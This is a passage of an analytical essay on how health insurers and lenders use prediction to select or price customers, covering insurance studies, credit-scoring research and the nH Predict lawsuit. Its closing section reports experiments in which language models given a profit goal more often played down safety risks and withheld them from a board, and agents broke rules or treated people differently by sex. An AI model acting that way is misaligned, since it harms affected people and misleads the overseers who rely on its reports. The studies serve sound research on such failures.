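Costly people may also avoid a plan for reasons of their own. Government employees in Spain can choose each year between the public health service and private insurers, which receive a fixed payment that varies only with age. For people over 74, this payment is less than a third of what the public service spends on an average person of that age, although it excludes medicines and some expensive services. *Unravelling risk selection in Spanish general government employee mutual funds* (Pinilla, López-Valcárcel and Bernal-Delgado, 2024) uses about 3 million admissions to public hospitals in the Valencia region from 2010 to 2015 to compare government employees who had chosen public care with other patients of the same age, sex and town. Among these patients, the government employees had 31 percent higher odds of having cancer and more than two and a half times the odds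 of having lymphoma.

A national survey found no difference in cancer rates between government employees and other people, so employees with cancer seem to be moving into public care. Spain's ombudsman had also reported that private insurers were stopping treatment for some of these members, mainly in cancer care and psychiatry. But people with cancer may be moving because they prefer a large public hospital. Pinilla and colleagues fairly describe their findings as indirect evidence of selection.

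*Empirical Characteristics of Affordable Care Act Risk Transfer Payments* (Guan and Braverman, 2022) examines payments between insurers in the US small-employer market. These transfers would be fairly small if sick people were spread among insurers by chance, but chance cannot explain at least 60 percent of the money transferred. Some insurers may have pursued profitable customers, while others may have recorded diagnoses more thoroughly or had a well-known name that attracted sick people. The data cannot separate these causes, just as MedPAC cannot fully separate the causes of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage.

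Insurers can also influence the choices that members seem to make for themselves. Geruso and colleagues cite research by Aizawa and Kim on insurers' use of advertising to attract healthier customers. If an advertisement reaches only healthy people, the insurer has selected the people who join because of it, even if they joined voluntarily.

### Experiments with invented patients

An experiment can use fictitious applicants to keep members' own choices from affecting the results. Bauhoff (2012), in *Do health plans risk-select?*, had such applicants from different parts of Germany contact the country's public health insurers, known as sickness funds. The funds have to accept everyone who applies, but they were less likely to respond to and follow up with applicants from regions with higher medical costs, such as West Germany.

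This experiment is better evidence of avoidance than any comparison of members, because the applicants did not choose how the funds treated them. The funds could have predicted who would be costly just by reading an address. Ignoring an inquiry is also an easy way to avoid someone, because the person has no refusal to challenge. But an applicant who persists can still join, and regions differ in other ways, such as how much a fund wants to grow there. The experiment shows that funds treated applicants differently, but not how many costly people they avoided enrolling as a result.

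Doctors also sort patients by profit. Werbeck, Wübker and Ziebarth (2020) had the same hypothetical patient call 991 medical practices in Germany to ask for an allergy test, a hearing test or a stomach examination. Official fees are more than twice as high for privately insured patients as for publicly insured ones, and practices were 7 percent more likely to offer the privately insured patient an appointment. Because the care needed was the same, the practices were responding to revenue and not to a prediction of cost. The result shows that regulated prices can lead to selection even when no one is allowed to charge more, though it doesn't show what insurers do.

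### Brokers and disabled customers

The closest thing to documented intent to avoid costly members is a lawsuit that the US government filed on May 1, 2025. The government accuses three insurers, Aetna, Elevance Health and Humana, of paying brokers hundreds of millions of dollars in illegal kickbacks for bringing them Medicare Advantage members from 2016 to at least 2021. According to the Justice Department's *The United States Files False Claims Act Complaint*, Aetna and Humana also threatened to withhold the money unless brokers enrolled fewer disabled people, whom the two insurers considered less profitable. In response, brokers allegedly rejected referrals of disabled people and steered them toward other plans. The complaint also alleges that Humana's executives knew this broke federal anti-discrimination law, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *DOJ sues major insurers, brokers over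 alleged Medicare Advantage kickbacks*.

If the government is right, the case shows every step from insurers expecting a loss to people being turned away, even in a program with risk adjustment, where payments already take disability into account. But the Justice Department noted when it filed the complaint that no court had found the companies liable, and KFF Health News' *Trump’s DOJ Accuses Medicare Advantage Insurers of Paying ‘Kickbacks’ to Brokers* reported that all of them denied the allegations and planned to fight them. The alleged prediction is also crude, since the government says the insurers avoided disabled people as a group, not that they used a model to score individuals.

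### Tools that predict who will be costly

Wharam and Weiner (2012), in *The Promise and Peril of Healthcare Forecasting*, reported that some vendors of predictive models "openly acknowledge" that insurers can use their tools to avoid high-risk patients or to find people who will stay healthy. Weiner helped develop a widely used system of this kind, for which his university receives royalties, so he had no obvious interest in making the industry look bad. But the vendors' acknowledgment doesn't show that insurers use the tools this way. Wharam and Weiner wrote that all major US health insurers used predictive models, and that the main known use was to find people likely to incur high costs and manage their care.

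Even that use can leave people out. Some plans excluded patients with mental illness, addiction or a language barrier from these programs because they expected these patients to benefit little. Ranking patients by expected benefit would exclude the same people if the ranking relied on how well existing programs work, though a program with interpreters might help them.

Insurers have the staff to build their own models. Rose and colleagues cite a McKinsey estimate that about 153,000 US workers had advanced analytic skills, of whom 22,300 worked in insurance, including 9,600 who were not actuaries. The estimate covers every kind of insurance and doesn't show what the models are for.

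*Accurate and Interpretable Machine Learning for Transparent Pricing of Health Insurance Plans* (Kshirsagar, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) describes in detail a model that Lumiata, a health data company, built with a large, unnamed US insurer. The model predicts how much each employer's workers will cost in the next year, so that the insurer can decide what to charge when the employer renews its policy. It first predicts the cost of each worker and family member from thousands of facts about their diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory tests and past bills. A second model then forecasts the whole group's cost from the average of these predictions and from factors such as the group's size and its share of very expensive members.

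The team used the records of 14 million people and tested the model on 648 employer groups with about 350,000 members. The model's average error was 20 percent smaller than that of the insurer's existing method. The team especially wanted to identify groups that would cost less than 95 percent of the insurer's forecast, because the insurer could give them a discount and still make money. The model flagged 84 percent of these groups, and 65 percent of all the groups it flagged did cost that little.

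The recommendation is a discount of at least 5 percent when the model predicts a lower cost than the insurer does, and no change otherwise. The insurer could have offered such a discount to about half of the groups and remained profitable. Better prediction makes insurance cheaper for those employers, but it also helps the insurer keep the healthiest groups, much as commercial insurers once used lower rates to draw healthy workers away from Blue Cross. A competitor without such a model would be left with more of the groups that cost more than expected.

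The study by Kshirsagar and colleagues is the clearest available example of a health insurer testing a model of individual patients' costs for a purpose other than helping them. It is closer to pricing by risk than to avoiding costly people, though. Kshirsagar and colleagues write that such methods can make insurers more competitive by "avoiding adverse risk", but the procedure they describe does not call for raising any group's price or turning any group away.

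## Whether better predictions bring borrowers in or shut them out

A person who costs a health insurer a lot of money benefits from the insurance, because the insurer pays their bills. A borrower who defaults also costs the lender money, but may end up worse off than without the loan. They lose the down payment, the installments they have paid and often the car or house, and the default makes it harder to borrow again. So refusing a loan can protect the borrower, which is rarely true of refusing someone health insurance. Lenders can also profit from loans that harm the borrower.

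Let *d* be the chance that a borrower defaults. The lender expects to gain if (1 − *d*) times its profit on a repaid loan is more than *d* times its loss on a default. The same formula applies to the borrower, with different amounts. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Used-car loan at a high interest rate | Mortgage |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's gain if the borrower repays | $4,000 | $6,000 |
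| Lender's loss if the borrower defaults | $1,500 | $60,000 |
| Lender gains on average if *d* is below | 73% | 9% |
| Borrower's gain from a loan they repay | $1,000 | $30,000 |
| Borrower's loss if they default | $4,000 | $50,000 |
| Borrower gains on average if *d* is below | 20% | 38% |

The lender wants to make the car loan to someone with a 50 percent chance of defaulting, even though that person would be better off without it. The lender refuses the mortgage to someone with a 20 percent chance of defaulting, who would on average gain from it. Approval rates alone therefore can't show whether better prediction has helped borrowers.

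### A car lender that began to score its customers

The car loan in the table resembles loans made by a real company. Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, studied a US company that sells used cars on credit to people with low incomes or poor credit records. It charged nearly 30 percent interest, and fewer than 40 percent of its borrowers repaid in full. In the highest-risk group, 70 percent of buyers defaulted, but the company still made a small profit on this group after paying about $1,000 per loan in selling and collection costs.

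Until June 2001, employees at each dealership assessed applicants in person, and every buyer had to pay at least $600 down. The company then began scoring each applicant using credit bureau records. In the first year, 50 percent of borrowers in the safest third repaid in full, compared with 31 percent in the riskiest third.

State laws cap interest rates, and most of the loans were already at or near the cap, so the company could not charge risky customers more interest. Like a health insurer under community rating, it had to sort them another way, so it raised the minimum down payment to as much as $1,500 for the riskiest applicants. Its customers had so little cash that every extra $100 required up front made them two to three percentage points less likely to buy.

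| Change after scoring began | Highest-risk applicants | Lowest-risk applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who bought a car | Fell by more than half, from almost one in four | Hardly changed |
| Default rate among buyers | Fell from 70% to 62% | Hardly changed |
| Average down payment | +$309 | +$234 |
| Company's cost of the car | +$184 | +$431 |
| Company's profit per buyer | +$1,205 | +$1,059 |

The company earned more from both its riskiest and its safest customers. It lost many of the riskiest, and those who still bought repaid more. It let the safest customers borrow more and sold them better cars, but the price they paid rose by $1,125, far more than the company's cost did. These customers may not have gained, since they paid nearly 30 percent interest on the larger loan.

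Out of 1,000 high-risk applicants, about 240 would have bought a car before scoring, and 168 of them would have defaulted. If 110 bought after scoring, 68 would have defaulted. So, as a rough estimate, 130 people went without a car, of whom about 100 would have defaulted and 30 would have repaid. This assumes that the larger down payment changed only who bought, although it may also have given buyers more reason to keep paying. The change probably kept more people from defaulting than from buying a car they could afford. But some people who default may still value the months they could drive to work.

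The study covers one company before and after it adopted credit scoring, while the economy was slowing. When Einav, Jenkins and Levin accounted for local unemployment and house prices, the estimated gain in profit per buyer grew. They also asked whether the score replaced employees' judgment. In their draft, they found little evidence that profits at different dealerships converged. The published version, *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending* (2013), reports that profits did converge, which suggests that the score made up for poor judgment at some dealerships.

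### Who gains when mortgage lenders use machine learning

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, asked what would happen if mortgage lenders replaced traditional statistics with machine learning. Using administrative data on US mortgages, they predicted default with a logit, a standard statistical model, and with machine learning models, which can find more complicated patterns. They then used the predictions in a simple model of the credit market to simulate who would get a loan and at what interest rate.

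According to a later summary by researchers at the Philadelphia Fed, the study found that more people would get a mortgage with the new technology. But interest rates would differ more between racial groups and within each group, and Black and Hispanic borrowers would be disproportionately less likely to gain from the technology.

Approvals and price gaps can increase together. Suppose lenders refuse anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 15 percent, and the old model puts 20 applicants at 18 percent. A better model puts ten of them at 12 percent and ten at 24 percent. Lenders now accept the first ten, but charge them more than they charge safer borrowers.

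Fuster and colleagues give two reasons why a better model could affect racial groups differently. One is flexibility, the ability to fit the true relationship between default and a fact lenders are allowed to use. Suppose equal numbers of people have low, middle and high credit scores, and the simple model can only fit a straight line through their default rates.

| Credit score | True default rate | Simple model's prediction |
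|---|---|---|
| Low | 18% | 16% |
| Middle | 6% | 10% |
| High | 6% | 4% |

A flexible model would predict the true default rates. People with middle scores would then look safer and everyone else riskier. If most members of a group have low scores, most of them would pay more to borrow, even though the model has learned nothing about their race.

The other reason is triangulation, in which a model infers a forbidden trait from permitted facts, as car insurers can infer sex from occupation. Researchers can test for this by letting the simple model use race directly. If its predictions then nearly match the machine learning model's, the two models had differed mostly because the machine learning model was inferring race. Any large differences that remain must come from flexibility.

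Fuster and colleagues attribute the larger differences in interest rates mainly to the new model's flexibility. If they are right, forbidding lenders to use race or close substitutes for it would not prevent most of the effect. A rule that lenders choose the fairer of two equally accurate models would not prevent it either, because the flexible model is more accurate. Society would have to decide whether people with low scores should pay for a risk that the old model understated.

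### What online lenders have done

Online lenders, often called fintech lenders, advertise that they use data from outside the credit report to find good borrowers whom banks overlook. Di Maggio and Yao (2021) examined this claim in *Fintech Borrowers*, using credit bureau records on 3.8 million unsecured personal loans from 2012 to 2017, about a fifth of them from online lenders.

Most of the online lenders' customers already had access to credit. They typically had credit scores between 640 and 720, and banks lent more than online lenders to people with low scores. In the first 15 months, online borrowers were 1.1 percentage points more likely to fall behind on the loan than bank borrowers with similar credit records in the same ZIP code. This is a large difference, since only about 1.4 percent of all the loans became delinquent.

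Many people take out such loans to pay off credit cards, and at first this seemed to work. In the quarter after the loan, online borrowers' total debt fell by about $3,000 compared with similar bank borrowers. But it soon rose by more than it had fallen, as they ran up their card balances again. They were also slightly more likely to buy a car. A year after the loan, they were over 5 percentage points more likely to be behind on at least one account.

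The online lenders probably did not lose money on these defaults. They charged people with low scores 2.8 percentage points more interest than banks did, and people with short credit histories over 5 points more. People with scores above 700 paid 1.5 points less than at banks. The online lenders' rates also predicted defaults better than the banks' rates did. Lenders in this market could therefore accept people they expected to default more often, as long as the other borrowers paid enough.

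Di Maggio and Yao found little sign that online lenders were using the new kinds of data. Credit scores, loan sizes and dates explained 44 percent of the variation in online lenders' interest rates, but only 2 percent of the variation in banks'. Online lenders seem to have relied more on the credit report than banks did, and may have missed what a loan officer could learn about an applicant.

Di Maggio reached a more favorable conclusion with Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael in *Invisible Primes* (2022), a study of a platform that does use other data. The study found that such data help lenders reach people with low credit scores who default much less often than their scores suggest, according to *Fintech Innovations in Banking* (2025), a Philadelphia Fed working paper by Jagtiani, Lemieux and Goldstein.

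Jagtiani and colleagues also studied what happened when large US banks began working with companies that supply data and lending software. They compared loans from shortly before each partnership with loans from three to nine months after it. After partnering, banks gave higher credit card limits to people with low scores or none, but did not give them a larger share of new cards. Defaults in this group rose overall, though relatively less among people without a score. When the researchers left out one bank with an unusual strategy, defaults fell.

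Mortgage defaults fell among people with low or missing scores, and those who went on to repay got lower rates than standard risk factors would predict. But the share of new mortgages going to people with low or missing scores also fell overall, although it rose among people without a score and people with certain government-backed loans. The researchers saw only the loans that banks made, not the applications they refused, so fewer defaults could mean that banks found more good borrowers or that they turned away more of the risky ones. The study also had no comparison group of banks without such a partnership.

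### Why the findings differ

*Fintech lenders and borrowers screening* examined conforming mortgages, which meet the standards of the government-backed companies that buy home loans. It found that online lenders served people with lower credit scores than banks did, yet the online lenders' loans performed better, particularly for refinancing.

| | Loans | Compared with | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
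| Di Maggio and Yao | Unsecured personal loans, 2012–2017 | Similar people who borrowed from banks | Higher |
| *Invisible Primes* | Loans from one online platform | What borrowers' scores would suggest | Lower |
| Jagtiani and colleagues | Banks' cards and mortgages | The same banks' earlier loans | Mixed for cards, lower for mortgages |
| *Fintech lenders and borrowers screening* | Conforming mortgages, 2012–2022 | Banks' mortgages | Lower |

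Part of the disagreement comes from comparing online borrowers with different groups. Suppose 12 percent of people with a certain score default. An online lender picks a group of them with a 9 percent default rate, and a bank's loan officers pick a group with a 6 percent default rate. The online borrowers then default less often than the average for their score but more often than the bank's borrowers.

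The type of loan also matters. Refinancing a mortgage often reduces the monthly payment, whereas a personal loan that pays off a credit card leaves the borrower free to use the card again. Some people may also go to an online lender only after a bank has refused them. Di Maggio and Yao matched borrowers on many characteristics and compared the same people before and after the loan, but they could not rule this out. Of the four studies, theirs is the best on the overall results of online personal lending in those years. *Invisible Primes* is more informative about what a lender can achieve with better data.

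### One lender's model and another lender's customers

When one lender gets better at choosing borrowers, it changes who is left for the others. Suppose 116 people each want to borrow $1,000, and 100 would repay while 16 would repay nothing. A bank lends to the people it considers safe. A second lender can't tell the rest apart, so it charges them all a rate that just covers its losses.

| The bank's customers | People left for the second lender | Second lender's rate |
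|---|---|---|
| 60 who repay, 6 who default | 40 who repay, 10 who default | 25% |
| 60 who repay, none who default | 40 who repay, 16 who default | 40% |
| 70 who repay, 6 who default | 30 who repay, 10 who default | 33% |

In the second row, the bank can now identify the six people who would have defaulted. They apply to the second lender instead, and the 40 reliable borrowers there pay more interest to cover the defaults. If the law caps interest at 36 percent, the second lender closes and all 40 lose access to credit, even though no one's assessment of them has changed. In the third row, the bank has identified ten more reliable borrowers. Those ten gain, but the 30 who remain with the second lender pay more.

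Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat (2025), in *Equilibrium Spillover of Big Data*, built a model of such a market. Borrowers differ in whether they will repay and in how opaque they are, meaning how hard this is to find out. Lenders can pay for more precise screening. If a crude lender judges someone correctly, a more precise lender does too. The market then divides into three parts:

- Traditional lenders offer one low rate to people who are easy to assess and reject the rest.
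- High-tech lenders spend heavily on screening and charge more the harder a borrower is to assess.
- Other lenders accept anyone at a very high rate and do no screening.

As in the example, the first kind of lender makes loans to some people who will default, and the second and third kinds benefit from these mistakes.

Farboodi and colleagues then let new lenders enter with better technology, assuming that AI makes it cheaper to screen the most opaque borrowers. The new lenders take customers from the lenders that accept anyone. Those lenders have already raised their money, so they have to cut their rates to lend it all. As a result, even opaque borrowers whom the AI lenders reject pay less. In the example, by contrast, the second lender raised its rate because it had no spare money it needed to lend.

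Open banking rules, which make banks share customers' data, can instead hurt the borrowers who are hardest to assess. The model assumes that these rules mainly help new lenders assess people who are already fairly easy to assess. The hardest-to-assess borrowers gain if the rules cover only the easiest cases, but lose if they cover a wider range. These are short-term results from a preliminary draft, in which existing lenders can change their rates but not their technology or the amount they lend. The benefit from AI might shrink if those lenders could withdraw their money.

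Reliable borrowers can also lose access to credit. In *Fintech Lending and Credit Market Competition*, Chu and Wei modeled two banks and an online lender, and found that good borrowers may have a harder time getting a loan if the online lender screens better than the banks. One reason this can happen is that a bank has to worry that anyone who applies has already failed the online lender's more accurate screening.

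### People with thin credit files

Some borrowers are hard to assess because lenders have little data on them. Jagtiani and colleagues cite a 2015 estimate that 26 million Americans had no credit record and almost 20 million more had one that was too short or too old to produce a score. In 2022 the credit bureau Experian counted 62 million people with thin files, but that count includes anyone with fewer than five accounts, so the higher number is not evidence that the problem has grown.

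Suppose a lender accepts people whose risk of default is below 10 percent. Lena and Marco both have a risk of 5 percent. Lena's long record shows this, but Marco's file has only one recent account, and people with files like his default 15 percent of the time, so the lender refuses him. A better model that uses the same file cannot help him, because the file doesn't distinguish him from riskier people. The refusal also prevents him from building a record that would show his risk is low.

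Blattner and Nelson, in *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), found that US credit scores are less precise for groups that lenders have historically underserved. Most of the imprecision came from the information in their credit reports, not from how the scoring models used it. They estimated that making scores equally precise for everyone would roughly halve the gap in mortgage approval rates. This is a strong argument for collecting more data, such as rent payments, though the estimate depends on their model of the market. Liberman and colleagues studied the opposite policy in Chile, which took data away from lenders by deleting default records.

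More data will not help everyone with a thin file. Some are riskier than the average person with a similar file, and they currently benefit because lenders cannot tell them apart. Those who get loans may still pay high rates, as people with short credit histories did with online lenders.

### Predicting profit instead of repayment

The models so far have predicted default, but a lender can also predict how much money it will make from a customer, and this can lead it to choose different people. Suppose Nadia pays her credit card bill in full every month. The lender earns $100 a year from her purchases if she doesn't default and loses $3,000 if she does. Her risk of default is 1 percent, so the lender's expected profit is $69. Oscar carries a balance of $3,000 and sometimes pays late, so the lender earns $780 a year from him in interest and fees if he doesn't default. His risk of default is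 10 percent, but the lender's expected profit is $402 (before the cost of borrowing the money it lends). A model of profit would therefore rank Oscar above Nadia, even though he is more likely to default.

Ru and Schoar, in *Do Credit Card Companies Screen for Behavioral Biases?*, found that US card companies designed offers that fit this incentive. Offers to less-educated people tended to have lower introductory interest rates but higher late fees and over-limit fees. These terms earn the most from people who notice the introductory rate and underestimate how often they will pay late. The evidence shows who received which offers, but not whether the companies had models that predicted mistakes. As in inverse selection, the lender can profit if it understands customers' future behavior better than they do.

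Jagtiani and colleagues report a 2023 mortgage study by Chu and others, which found that automated systems charged women higher interest rates than manual assessment did. The models had learned that women were less sensitive to price. Price sensitivity predicts how much a lender can charge someone before they go elsewhere, not whether they will repay.

Repeat business can make risky borrowers more valuable too. In Di Maggio and Yao's data, people who had borrowed from an online lender were about 60 percent likely to use one again for their next loan, and those with low scores were even more likely to. A lender that counted this future income might accept someone whose first loan looked unprofitable.

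### When a refusal is a loss

Refusing someone a loan harms them if the loan would have left them better off than what they do instead. Marco would have repaid, so the refusal harms him if the terms were reasonable. Most of the high-risk people who no longer bought a used car probably did not lose much, because about three-quarters of them would have defaulted. But if a refused applicant turns to a more expensive lender, the original loan may have been better for them, even with a high risk of default.

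A default also does not prove that the loan was a mistake. Di Maggio and Yao found that people who had just lost their jobs became more likely to get a loan from an online lender, but not from a bank. Those who got an online loan fell behind on their debts more often than unemployed people without one. Yet their total debt fell, and their income was more likely to grow by over 5 percent. The loans may have given them time to find a better job, or the lenders may have chosen people who were likely to find one anyway.

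Lenders could try to predict such outcomes for borrowers. Credit bureau records, which lenders already use, show whether a borrower's total debt rises after a loan and whether the borrower falls behind on other accounts. But a lender that refused everyone it expected to harm would give up profitable business. In the car loan example, it would turn away every applicant with a default risk between 20 and 73 percent.

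## AI systems that pursue the goals of the institution using them

A used-car lender can profit from a customer who has a 50 percent chance of defaulting, even though that customer would on average be better off without the loan. The harm comes from the lender's goal, so it can occur even when the lender's model is accurate and its staff follow it exactly. An AI system that serves such a goal well can harm the people it scores.

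In *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system does what its operator wants, from social alignment, in which its conduct also takes account of the other people it affects. A failure of direct alignment is mainly an engineering problem, because the operator has stated the goal badly or the system has learned the wrong one. A failure of social alignment usually comes from a conflict between the operator's goals and other people's, so better engineering alone will not solve it, and someone has to make and enforce rules.

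The same act can be either kind of failure, depending on what the institution wants. In the opening example, a health plan with a flat payment gained $36,000 by losing a costly member and $1,600 by helping one. Suppose its managers tell an AI system to cut costs, and it finds a way to make the member leave. If the managers wanted healthier members and mentioned costs only because they are easy to measure, the system has not done what they wanted, and a better-stated goal would help. If they wanted the money, the system is directly aligned, and making it more capable would make things worse for the member. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was in the first situation, because it wanted to find the sickest patients and its algorithm found the most expensive, while the president of Mount St. Mary's was in the second.

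Social alignment also requires deciding whose interests count and how much. The other members of a health plan pay for the costly ones through their premiums. Someone who believes in actuarial fairness could call a system that charges Carla $600 socially aligned, but Stone would not.

### A forecast of how long patients will need care

The best-known dispute over such a system concerns nH Predict, which belongs to UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed the program and reviews post-acute care for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans. Post-acute care is the nursing and therapy that many older patients need for weeks after a hospital stay, often in a skilled nursing facility. The plaintiffs in Lokken v. UnitedHealth say in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that nH Predict forecasts how long a patient will stay by comparing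 their diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of about six million earlier patients.

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023) reports that his plan stopped paying for his nursing facility that July. His family appealed several times and lost, then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. Lokken's estate and other patients allege that UnitedHealthcare lets the forecast determine when payment ends, whatever a patient's doctor recommends. They cite STAT News reporting that naviHealth aimed to keep nursing stays within 1 percent of the forecast, and they allege that it disciplined or fired employees who departed from it. For a 20-day stay, 1 percent is about five hours. If the target applied to the average over many patients,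 though, it would have left room for exceptions.

UnitedHealth Group denies that it uses nH Predict to refuse care. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the program as a planning aid, which also estimates how much a patient will recover and what help they will need at home. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, work for naviHealth and may approve care but not deny it. When a coordinator can't tell whether Medicare's rules cover further care, one of about 122 doctors reviews the case. The company says these doctors do not rely on the forecast.

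Even if this is true, the forecast can affect when a patient loses cover, because coordinators use it to help them choose the date of the next review. Suppose two patients would each lose cover at their next review, and the program forecasts a stay of 14 days for one and 21 for the other. If the coordinators schedule the reviews to match, the first patient loses cover a week earlier than the second, even though no doctor has looked at the forecast. This is an inference from the company's description of the process and does not show that real patients lost care this way.

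The forecast is also based on how long similar patients stayed, not on how long this patient needs to stay. If insurers cut many of the earlier stays short, a model trained on those records would treat the shortened stays as normal. The lawsuit may never reveal whether this happened, because the court has refused to make the company hand over the program's data, rules or source code.

### What the 90 percent figure measures

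News reports often repeat the plaintiffs' claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". The plaintiffs base this figure on their belief that patients who challenge a denial win more than 90 percent of the time, and they count each reversal as an error by the program. They did not compare its forecasts with the care patients turned out to need. UnitedHealth Group denies the claim in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) and adds that the figure seems to describe Medicare Advantage plans in general.

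Patients who appeal are probably not typical of everyone who is denied care. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that all private Medicare plans together denied 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 percent of these denials, and more than 80 percent of the appeals succeeded, so about 10 percent of all denials were overturned. Counting those as wrong, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 10 percent, if every unchallenged denial was correct, to about 98 percent, if every unchallenged denial was mistaken. But some reversals may reflect medical records that the plan had not seen when it first decided.

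The plaintiffs also allege that the company counts on only 0.2 percent of patients appealing. That number comes from a study of the Affordable Care Act's marketplace plans, so it is not evidence about Medicare patients. The outcome of an appeal also doesn't settle who was right in a particular case. Lokken lost his appeal, so the plaintiffs' own measure would count his denial as correct.

### The Senate inquiry and the state of the lawsuit

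A comparison over time is more informative. In October 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, had refused 10.9 percent of requests for post-acute care in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022. The rise fits the plaintiffs' account, but the figures do not isolate the effect of the forecasts, because naviHealth took over the whole review process with its own staff and procedures. The figures also include requests for care in rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals, where naviHealth does not use nH Predict, according to company evidence that the court accepted.

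In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in the case because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims concern the company's contracts with its members, in which it promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care. The court will therefore not decide whether the patients needed more care. If the plaintiffs win, they will have shown that the company broke that promise, but not that it wanted to get rid of costly members.

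The documents from the lawsuit may matter more than the verdict. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of March 9 requires the company to disclose what it wanted nH Predict to achieve, how much it expected to save on post-acute care by buying naviHealth, and how it evaluated and disciplined care coordinators. The company must also produce its internal AI Review Board's communications about the program. At Mount St. Mary's, similar records showed the purpose of the freshman survey.

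In August 2026, UnitedHealth Group asked to add a defense under the filed-rate doctrine, which blocks some lawsuits that would in effect change a price regulators have accepted (*Defendants' Motion to Amend*, 2026). A magistrate judge at the US District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed the change on September 1 and told the two sides to propose new dates for the rest of the case. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), from May, gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask to represent all affected members and set the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. The court had not certified a class of those members when the company filed its answer on September 4. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar suit, and Cigna is defending one over a different program.

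### Limiting care and losing members

Refusing to pay for a member's care is different from keeping that person out, because the plan has already accepted the member and gains by spending less while it continues to receive the payment. The power to refuse care can even give a plan a reason to keep someone it would otherwise avoid. Suppose a member brings in $30,000 a year and would cost $34,000, including $7,000 for three weeks of nursing. The plan loses $4,000 if it pays for everything but earns $3,000 if it refuses to pay for the nursing.

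But a refusal can also lead the member to leave the plan. Someone who expects to need nursing again has a reason to return to traditional Medicare, which then takes on the cost. The costly members whom Park and colleagues found leaving fit this pattern, although the researchers linked the departures to copayments, not refusals. Leaving is not easy for sick people, because in most states insurers can refuse to sell them supplementary cover for traditional Medicare if they did not buy it when they first became eligible.

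The plaintiffs in the Lokken case also allege that the company's denial letters told patients they were losing cover because they qualified for traditional Medicare, and directed them to enroll in it. If the company did this, it was avoiding costly patients outright by steering them out of its plans. The company denies the allegation. The allegation is also puzzling, because everyone in a Medicare Advantage plan qualifies for traditional Medicare.

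### Paying contractors from the care they refuse

In January 2026, Medicare began a trial that limits care but doesn't involve selecting who joins or leaves. Traditional Medicare has rarely required approval before treatment. According to Potter, it handled fewer than 400,000 approval requests in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million at private plans. Under the trial, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), technology companies use AI in six states to help review requests for treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. The software may support an approval, but only a licensed clinician can refuse a request.

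CMS pays each company a share of the spending it prevents, adjusted for measures of quality. If the share is 15 percent, a company earns $1,500 by refusing a $10,000 operation and nothing by approving it. It earns the $1,500 even if the patient needed the operation, unless an appeal, an audit or the quality adjustment catches the mistake. A flat fee for each review, with a penalty for refusals that are later overturned, would give the company less reason to refuse care that patients need.

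The contractors have no members, so they cannot profit by driving a costly person to a competitor. Refusing too much harms patients' care rather than their access to insurance. The difference may be small for the patient, but it matters to a regulator because better risk adjustment would not change the contractors' incentive.

### A profit goal in the instructions

Lokken and WISeR concern systems that do one task. Companies now also give general-purpose language models a role and a goal in ordinary business language. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested how such a goal affects a model's judgment. Eight models played a financial assistant at a fictional manufacturer. Each read a document about a possible safety problem, such as workplace accidents rising from one to two to four over three quarters. In every document, an expert at the company gave a reassuring explanation. The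 model had to rate the risk and recommend whether to tell the board.

An extra paragraph in some of the instructions told the model that its main objective was to maximize profitability and warned against both raising false alarms and missing real dangers. The study ran each of three documents 50 times on each model, without this paragraph and with two versions of it, for a total of 3,600 trials. With the main version, the share of responses that dismissed the risk rose by 6.8 percentage points, and the share that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4 to 60.5 percent.

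The models acknowledged the risk in more than 99 percent of their written reasoning. Without the profit goal, 56 percent of the reasoning used profit as an argument for raising the alarm, for instance because an accident would cost more than an investigation. With the goal, that share fell to 46 percent, and more of the reasoning used profit to dismiss the concern.

So then removed the warnings about false alarms and missed dangers, and varied only the goal, using four of the models.

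| Goal in the instructions | Change in responses that dismissed the risk |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | +9.7 points |
| Growth | +9.7 points |
| Profit | +8.3 points |
| Sound business judgment | +7.2 points |
| Profit and safety | +6.4 points |
| Safety only | +0.6 points |

A deployer can therefore get this effect without mentioning profit. Adding safety to the profit goal may not remove the effect, though the result for the combined goal fell just short of statistical significance.

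In this experiment, So deliberately used borderline documents, which limits what the results can show. A reasonable reviewer could have accepted the expert's explanation, so dismissing the risk was not always a mistake, and every model flagged obvious dangers, whatever its goal. Two models shifted by more than 15 points, while three, including Claude Haiku 4.5, hardly changed. The models tested were mostly smaller or older than the best ones now in use. The effect also appeared in five other industries, including healthcare. But the experiment did not test how models treat people they score, so it doesn't show whether a model that plays down an accident report would also treat a costly patient worse.

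*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models that had tools for trading, setting wages, advising customers and making credit decisions. Each of the 828 test cases contained a rule the model should not break. Some cases tested whether a model treated otherwise identical people differently because of a trait such as sex. One model never did, while the worst did so in 57 percent of the decisions it made.

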